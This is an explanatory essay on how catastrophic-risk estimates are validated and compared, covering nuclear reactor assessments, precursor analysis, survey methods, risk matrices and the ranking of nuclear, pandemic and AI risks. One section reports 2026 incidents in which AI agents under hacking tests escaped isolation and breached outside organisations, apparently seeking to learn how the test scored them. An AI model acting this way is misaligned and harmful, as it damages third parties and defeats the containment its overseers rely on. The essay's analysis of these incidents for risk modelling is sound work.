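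Counting less severe events gives analysts more data. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared the costs of 99 events on Sovacool's list with the costs that risk assessments implied. It found that the assessments underestimated the frequency of events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. But the list covers several kinds of nuclear facility, so part of the gap may come from comparing different things.

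### The regulator's defence

Siu and colleagues, writing for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, objected that using a world average means treating all plants as interchangeable. A reactor's risk depends on details such as its backup generators and the local flood hazard, and operators have changed many plants because of accidents or earlier risk assessments. Recent risk estimates covered 61 American reactors and were not meant to describe Chernobyl. They ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000.

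The American record does not contradict them, but mainly because it is so short. It includes one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. Siu and colleagues calculated that the 90 per cent range for the true rate runs from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year. If the rate were 1 in 20,000, a record this long would have a 17 per cent chance of including at least one accident.

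The objection to a world average is reasonable, but it makes the estimates very hard to refute. Operators change their plants after an accident, and analysts can then say that the old record no longer applies. Siu and colleagues added up the estimates for all American plants and got about a 1 in 200 chance of a core-damage accident each year. If that is right, the country has a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without one, but it would still have a 61 per cent chance if the true yearly risk were ten times higher.

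Siu and colleagues also wrote that "PRAs do not make predictions". They compared an assessment to a calculation that two dice are most likely to add up to seven, which does not mean that the next throw will. But enough throws can show whether the dice are loaded, and estimates for a hundred reactors likewise imply how many accidents to expect. Siu and colleagues accepted that analysts should re-examine their methods if their estimates differ greatly from world experience.

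Fukushima was also an extreme case of failures with a shared cause. According to Raju, the tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a year, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. In real assessments, analysts allow for shared causes, but they then have to estimate how often a tsunami that large occurs, and Raju considers such estimates crude.

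These doubts extend beyond nuclear power. In *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) noted that several industries use quantitative risk analysis widely, but that far fewer researchers have studied whether it is valid. In *Conclusions*, the last chapter of his book *Quantitative Risk Assessment* (2011), Aven (2012) found that assessments do not in general meet the criteria for reliability and validity, though some do under certain conditions, depending on their purpose.

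Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, points out that defenders of the method have to distinguish good assessments from bad ones. That defence is useful only if reviewers can tell them apart before an accident, and he describes such review as a black art.

### Learning from near misses

Events that could have led to a disaster are more common than disasters. In precursor analysis, engineers take an event that really happened at a plant and calculate the chance that it would have gone on to damage the core. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes two kinds of precursor. In one, something that starts an accident sequence, such as a loss of power, has actually occurred. In the other, equipment was faulty for a time but nothing set off an accident. For faulty equipment, the formula is:

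Chance of core damage = 1 − e^(−f × T)

Here *f* is the yearly rate of core damage during the fault, and *T* is how long the fault lasts in years. Suppose a plant's normal rate is 1 in 20,000 a year, but a broken generator raises it to 1 in 1,000 a year and goes unnoticed for a tenth of a year. The chance of core damage in that time is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 200,000 if the generator had worked.

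The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranks precursors in this way and reports on them every year. Analysts can also add up the probabilities. If a country's reactors had 40 precursors a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, the expected number of accidents from them would be 0.004 a year. If the plants' own risk assessments implied only 0.0004, those assessments would probably be underestimating how often accident sequences begin. But the 1 in 10,000 comes from the same kind of model, so both figures would omit any shared cause that analysts had overlooked.

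Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, used near misses to estimate how often reactor cores melt, then combined the result with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats severe accidents as smaller incidents that got worse, so analysts can learn from the much longer record of small incidents. This works less well for a disaster that begins differently from those incidents, such as one caused by a tsunami.

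False alarms of nuclear attack are precursors too, but Barrett and colleagues had only an incomplete record of them. Missing reports can distort estimates of both how often alarms occur and how likely each is to reach a country's leaders. Suppose there are 100 false alarms and two reach the leaders, but the public hears of only ten, including those two. Alarms would seem a tenth as common as they are, and each would seem ten times as likely to reach the leaders. The two errors cancel out only if every alarm that reaches the leaders becomes public.

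Governments also change their practices after near misses. In the 1960s, American aircraft carrying nuclear weapons crashed or accidentally dropped them. According to the National Academies, these accidents led the United States to stop keeping armed bombers in the air at all times. It also made its weapons safer. One rule required that if a weapon's conventional explosive went off at a single point, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million. Showing this through trials alone would take about three million without a failure, so engineers relied on probabilistic methods. Few assessments examined whether such an accident during a crisis could start a war.

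Laboratory accidents can also go unreported. A worker who breathes in a pathogen but never falls ill may not know that anything went wrong, and one who does know may not report it for fear of punishment. A laboratory that encourages reporting may therefore appear less safe than one that hides its mistakes.

### Testing part of a model

Analysts can also check single steps of a model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared the failure rates in risk assessments with how components had performed in use, and found them generally consistent. Siu and colleagues were not surprised, because analysts had taken many of the rates from operating experience. The commission also compared estimates for five types of safety system with experience. Four were reasonably close, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. But accurate failure rates do not show whether analysts have missed a cause of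 failure, such as a flood that could stop every pump.

Sensitivity analysis involves changing one input at a time to see how much the result moves. If doubling the number of attackers hardly changes the estimated harm, an error in that number matters little. But this tests only how the model behaves. If the model leaves out a route to disaster, its results can be stable and still far too low.

In back-testing, analysts give a model only the information available at some past date and compare its results with what happened next. If a model predicts 200 cyberattacks in a year and the records show 100, the model may be wrong by a factor of two, or victims may have reported only half the attacks. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues said that back-testing is difficult even when records exist, because sources vary widely in the damage they report. Lists of software flaws usually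 do not record whether an attacker used AI.

### Why AI risk models have not had this test

Jackson and colleagues consider validation one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Flood models can be compared with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that analysts worry about have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. Analysts need outcomes to validate a risk model, yet the model is meant to help prevent those outcomes, and the workshop did not resolve this problem.

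It did suggest some partial tests, such as comparing a model's estimates with the results of experiments on how much AI helps people. A similar comparison in the Active Site trial showed that forecasters had mistaken expectations about novices. Analysts have to write down their estimates before adding the results to the model, because a model that already includes the results will naturally match them.

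These experiments may become harder to run. As people use AI for more of their ordinary work, researchers will have fewer records of attacks without AI to compare with AI-assisted ones. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may then have to recruit participants and withhold AI from some of them.

Another proposal is to list every assumption in a model, with the evidence for it and how confident the analysts are. If a model assumes that only experts can carry out a certain step, a report of a novice doing so should prompt a revision. The workshop's experts did not agree on how often to update models, but generally thought that updates should follow new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, rather than a fixed schedule. Keeping such a list takes few resources compared with running a trial, but someone has to watch for the evidence and have the authority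 to change the model.

### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, although the test was supposed to keep them isolated. METR thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the test scored them. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

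Published work had already described much of this pathway. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers a model that can attack well-defended systems without human help. Chin had pointed out that AI agents might carry out a whole cyberattack alone, and Mylius had analysed how a developer could lose control of an agent working inside the company.

The most detailed estimates of cyber risk, by Murray and colleagues, cover nine scenarios, all with human attackers, from amateurs to a leading state. None covers an AI agent that attacks a company because of how a test scores the agent. The team favoured kinds of attack that were already common, which tends to exclude unprecedented ones. Jackson and colleagues also note that the standard frameworks for describing cyberattacks were built around human attackers, and that loss of control has no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

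The developers may have had unpublished threat models that included such an attack. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the developers missed the scenario or knew of it and judged it unlikely, and these two mistakes need different corrections.

If the scenario was on the list, the developer can revise the probability it assigned. Suppose the developer was 90 per cent sure that the yearly chance of such a breach was 1 per cent, and thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it was 20 per cent. Its overall estimate would be 2.9 per cent a year. After a breach in the first year, the probability that the higher figure is right rises from 10 to about 69 per cent, and the overall estimate rises to about 14 per cent.

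If the developer missed the scenario, it has no estimate to revise, so it has to add the scenario and look for others like it. Reactor analysts did this after a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which the Reactor Safety Study had treated only briefly. Later assessments included detailed models of fires. Analysts can also find such gaps before an accident. A 1990 French study showed that core damage could, in some conditions, be about as likely when a reactor was at low power or shut down as when it was at full power. American regulators then commissioned studies of two American plants.

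A developer might also have listed the scenario but given it a low probability because it assumed the test was sealed off from outside systems. Anthropic's misconfigured tests show how that assumption can fail. A developer that relied on it should check it everywhere else it appears in the threat model, including in estimates for tests of biological knowledge or coding agents.

The incidents prove that these breaches can happen, but analysts cannot estimate how often unless developers also report how many comparable tests ended without one.

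## Which methods do best when compared, and can they rank the three risks together?

There is no long record of catastrophes to check estimates against, so several reviewers have instead rated the methods on how well they use evidence, how they treat uncertainty and how much work they take. These ratings are expert opinions, since no reviewer has applied all the methods to one risk and compared their estimates with what happened.

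In an early review, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel (2013) compared methods for estimating the chance of human extinction on the effort they take, their transparency, their credibility and their accuracy in other fields. One of these methods, evidential reasoning, lets an analyst leave part of the question open. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, illustrate it with evidence that people adapt well to changes in their environment. An analyst might decide that this evidence gives 30 per cent support to humanity surviving the next 1,000 years and 10 per cent to its not surviving, and assign the other 60 per cent to neither. An ordinary probability would force her to divide that 60 per cent between the two outcomes.

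### Ten methods rated

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods, including some that nobody had yet used for this purpose. Their criteria include rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and usefulness (for making policy and explaining the risk to others). An asterisk marks a rating they were less sure of.

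| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
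| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

The best-known philosophical argument is the doomsday argument. It holds that any given person is unlikely to be among the first 5 per cent of all people who will ever live, so there will probably be no more than 19 future people for every person born so far. Different versions lead to very different conclusions. One gives a less than 2.5 per cent chance that humanity will die out within the next 5,100 years, while another gives a 20 per cent chance that it will die out within the next century.

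Simple models use more evidence, but analysts using the same model can still reach very different answers by choosing different inputs. Two groups of scientists estimated the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread outside the laboratory. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. One group was arguing for a moratorium on such research and the other was defending it, so this was not a neutral test of the method.

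Historical records also cannot include human extinction, however likely it was, because nobody would be left to record it.

Surveys avoid that problem, but averaged answers can be inconsistent. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 10, 90 and 1 per cent. The medians are 50 and 10 per cent, which multiply to 5 per cent. But multiplying each expert's two answers first gives overall estimates of 9, 45 and 0.1 per cent, with a median of 9 per cent.

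In structured elicitation, an interviewer can check whether experts understand the question. David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and many at first disputed that this could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave useful answers that agreed fairly well. One still thought it impossible, but explained that he expected public health measures always to stop such a disease in time. An ordinary survey would have recorded the experts' initial rejections but not their reasons.

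Beard and colleagues found that no method was best overall, and that each scored low or very low on at least one criterion. They advised researchers to choose a method according to their resources and purpose. They especially wanted more structured elicitation, and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and later surveys have since provided some.

The review also found that 45 per cent of its sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. Comparing the AI estimates with the figures for asteroids would therefore mean comparing opinions with astronomical observations.

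### Better methods and harder work

Seth Baum, who co-wrote the fault trees of nuclear war and superintelligence, published a reply in 2020. His organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, summarises it in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He noticed that the methods rated well for rigour, uncertainty and usefulness were rated poorly for accessibility, so a better analysis would generally take more work.

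The table mostly supports him. The three most accessible methods have the weakest results, while adapting a large scientific model scores high on everything except accessibility. Weighted opinions are an exception, because they are hard to produce and still score poorly. The pattern may partly reflect the raters' expectations, since the same people judged both the difficulty of each method and the quality of its results.

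Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off in their answer to Baum, but thought researchers could easily improve on both counts. For example, their original review cited evidence that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet few of those who had published personal estimates mentioned any such training. Beard and colleagues suggested this was partly because researchers who admit to being unsure may seem less credible.

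Baum also wanted analysts to separate the probability of an event from the probability that it would be severe enough to count:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(event) × P(harm reaches the threshold, given the event)

Suppose the chance of nuclear war this century is 20 per cent, and that such a war would have a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The probability of existential catastrophe is 2 per cent if the threshold is the end of civilisation, and 0.02 per cent if it is extinction. These invented figures differ a hundredfold although the analyst's beliefs about war are the same. Estimating how likely a war is to cause either outcome also requires different knowledge from estimating the chance of war, such as how survivors would grow food. Beard and colleagues added in their answer that terms like "existential catastrophe" can contain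 value judgements, so evidence alone may not settle where the threshold belongs.

### Methods for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

The National Academies committee compared methods for nuclear risks in 2023. The table covers six of them.

| Method | Suited to | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| First-strike stability analysis | Comparing weapons, alert levels and arms control options | Ignores most other reasons for war |
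| Probabilistic risk assessment | Tracing terrorists' routes to a weapon and testing defences | For nuclear war, the scenarios and their probabilities are hard to establish |
| Order-of-magnitude estimates | A rough figure for the overall risk | Relies on intuition; few people have tested it |
| Adversarial risk analysis | A few well-understood opponents | Hard to use for opportunistic terrorists |
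| Agent-based models | Seeing how the behaviour of many actors combines | Almost no data to check the results |
| Network models | Finding the shortest route to a weapon | Too complex when there are many options |

In first-strike stability analysis, analysts calculate how many weapons each side would have left if it attacked first and if it waited. Suppose two countries have 100 weapons each, and whichever attacks first keeps 60 and leaves the other with 20. In a crisis, each has a reason to strike before the other does. If both hid their weapons on submarines and would keep about 60 whether they struck first or not, that reason would largely disappear. The calculation helps a government decide where to base its weapons, but it does not show how likely a crisis is.

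The engineer Martin Hellman's order-of-magnitude method estimates the overall probability of nuclear war. He starts with a rate clearly too high, 1 per cent a day, and one he considers clearly too low, one in a million a year. He then moves each limit inwards by a factor of ten at a time until he can no longer easily rule it out. His own estimate is about 1 per cent a year, to the nearest order of magnitude. The record of avoiding nuclear war supports the upper limit well, since at 1 per cent a day the world would have only about a 2.6 per cent chance of avoiding it for a year. The record provides much less evidence for the lower limit, which depends mostly on Hellman's judgement.

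Agent-based models are computer simulations in which many virtual people or organisations follow set rules. Meteorologists can adjust a weather model by comparing its forecasts with the weather, but the committee found almost no comparable data for nuclear risk. An agent-based model could therefore show in detail how a group might obtain nuclear material without giving a reliable probability that it would.

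The National Academies concluded that different methods suit different situations and goals. Its committee thought comparisons between options might be easier to explain than absolute estimates, but noted that analysts generally need an absolute estimate to start from. For example, if one measure would halve the risk from smuggled material and another would halve the risk from insiders, analysts can't tell which is better without knowing roughly how large each risk is.

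A second committee spent seven months in classified meetings asking which methods US officials used. For nuclear war, its 2024 report lists mostly intelligence assessments, war games and discussion exercises, and only one entry, from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, mentions probabilistic models. For nuclear terrorism, the Department of Homeland Security and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported using probabilistic risk assessment. The list was not exhaustive, but the difference makes sense because terrorists have to complete physical steps that analysts can study separately. The National Academies recommended making policy officials aware of how risk methods could improve their options.

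### Combining the methods

*On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), edited by James Scouras for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, argues for combining methods. It examines historical case studies, expert elicitation, probabilistic risk assessment and complex systems theory, and finds none sufficient alone. For example, a historian may know why officers dismissed a past alarm, while an engineer can calculate how often a new sensor would raise one.

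Tonn and Stiefel had proposed giving the results of every method to a panel of experts, who would make an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues objected that this would merge different perspectives into one and could discard what was distinctive in each. It would also increase the cost, which might discourage researchers from starting.

Different methods may also use the same evidence. Barrett and colleagues based their rate of nuclear crises on the Cuban missile crisis, and Hellman used the same crisis to inform his intuition, so their estimates would not be independent measurements even if they agreed. A panel would need to know where each number came from, so it is better to keep the separate results and their sources alongside any combined figure.

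### Six hazards in one assessment

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks. RAND's resulting *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed published research and asked the same questions about each hazard, considering four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings.

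They deliberately did not make probabilities the main result. The evidence for many of the hazards was too sparse, and the processes behind them were so different that they thought a comparison of probabilities would hide more than it revealed. This is how they described the three risks:

| Risk | Most serious harm | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, possibly billions of indirect ones | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
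| Pandemic | Widespread illness and death, with economic and social disruption | Human behaviour raises it; science may reduce the severity | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on accidents and engineered pathogens |
| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks; could destabilise society or leave people without power | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The table does not rank the three risks, and the estimates could not support a ranking. They cannot even establish whether nuclear war is more likely than a supervolcanic eruption, a well-studied natural hazard. Willis and colleagues put the yearly chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.7 per cent over a century. Published estimates for nuclear war range from well below that figure to more than 100 times higher, so a government could rank either hazard first depending on which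 estimate it used.

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. This is reasonable, but it makes the risks harder to count separately. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic is 2 per cent, and half of that exists only because AI helps attackers. If an analyst counts the AI-assisted half under both headings, the total comes to 3 per cent instead of 2. Counting it only under pandemics makes AI look safer than it is. A government considering safeguards on AI models would want to see that half separately.

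In 2024, Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from people within 30 years, and regarded such scenarios as thought exercises. The breaches of outside companies by AI agents in 2026 fell far short of a takeover, but they provide some practical evidence about agents escaping their limits. Their assessment lists no measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe, because the possible routes were so poorly defined. That seems too pessimistic, since some preparations, such as stored food and backup communications, would help in many kinds of disaster.

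### Risks on a grid

The UK government's National Risk Register, updated in 2025, places different kinds of danger on the same grid, with five bands for likelihood and five for impact. For each danger, officials estimate the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event. They assess malicious attacks over two years and other events over five.

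Because of this difference in periods, an attack and an accident with the same yearly chance could appear in different likelihood bands. A danger with a steady 2 per cent chance each year has about a 4 per cent chance of occurring in two years, which falls in the register's third band (1 to 5 per cent). Its chance of occurring in five years is about 10 per cent, which falls in the fourth band (5 to 25 per cent).

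The grid includes cyberattacks but not AI as a whole, because the government treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, meaning a continuing challenge rather than a single event. A reader who sees only the grid could mistake this categorisation for a judgement that AI is less dangerous.

Grids like this are called risk matrices, and they are among the techniques that Koessler and Schuett strongly recommended to AI companies. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who later co-wrote the critique of terrorism odds with Brown, showed formally that they can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

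A simple risk matrix might divide likelihood at 50 per cent and losses at £50 million, rating a risk "low" if it falls below both thresholds and "medium" if it exceeds only one. A 70 per cent chance of losing £5 million is then rated "medium", with an expected loss of £3.5 million. A 40 per cent chance of losing £35 million is rated "low", although its expected loss is four times as large, at £14 million. Cox found that when more likely risks tend to be less severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Catastrophic risks often fit this pattern because the worst catastrophes are usually the rarest.

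One reply is that better bands would prevent many of these mistakes. E. S. Levine proposed in 2012 making the bands logarithmic, so that each covers the same ratio. The middle bands of the UK grid roughly do this, since each is about five times higher than the last. A danger in the third band for both likelihood and deaths has at most ten expected deaths (a 5 per cent chance of killing 200 people). One in the fourth band for both has at least slightly more than ten (a 5 per cent chance of killing 201), so the grid ranks the two correctly.

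But the top band for deaths starts just above 1,000 and has no upper limit. A 0.1 per cent chance of 500,000 deaths, or 500 expected deaths, falls in the lowest band for likelihood and the highest for deaths. A 25 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths, or 250 expected deaths, falls in the fourth band for both. Adding the band numbers gives six for the first risk and eight for the second, which ranks the smaller risk higher. This makes the grid least reliable for the deadliest events, which are the most important ones when comparing nuclear, biological and AI catastrophe.

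Defenders can also argue that a matrix is quick to make and easy to discuss, and that precise probabilities are often unavailable. These are fair reasons to use one to start a conversation, but they give little support for using one to divide a budget, especially when analysts could write each risk's estimated range beside its place on the grid.

### Screening and surveys

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a study supported by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), used a literature review and a survey to screen 302 hazards for the ability to escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. The hazards it discusses include volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, harmful algal blooms, and nuclear winter.

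Screening can draw attention to a hazard that specialists in nuclear war or AI would never consider. But it only identifies hazards that can escalate, so an algal bloom ends up on the same list as nuclear winter. A government would still need to know how likely each is to escalate and how many other things would have to go wrong first.

Opinion surveys produce rankings much more easily. The World Academy of Art and Science keeps a chart of reports, many of them annual, that compare global risks. One is the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, based on a survey of more than 900 experts. Such a survey is good evidence of what informed people worry about, but much weaker evidence of which danger is largest, because respondents may have different periods and severities in mind, and a recent event may affect all of them at once.

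The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament came closer to a common scale and is the fairest of these comparisons, because the same people estimated several risks using the same threshold and date. Its ranking still reflects the participants' beliefs, and AI's place in it depends on whether the reader trusts the experts or the superforecasters.

### When a government needs a ranking

Spending on a smaller risk can prevent more harm than spending the same amount on a larger one. Suppose a government could cut a 5 per cent risk from AI to 4.9 per cent, or spend the same amount cutting a 1 per cent risk from pandemics to 0.5 per cent. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, the second choice prevents five times as much expected harm. To choose, the government needs to know how much each measure would reduce the risk, which none of these grids or surveys shows.

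Baum points out in his reply that an action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. He also argues that decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final number. As GCRI summarises his view, quantifying a risk arguably matters only when the result would affect a real decision. Few measures are free of drawbacks, though. A government choosing between vaccine research and tests of AI models has to compare them, but it can try several plausible estimates and see whether the choice changes.
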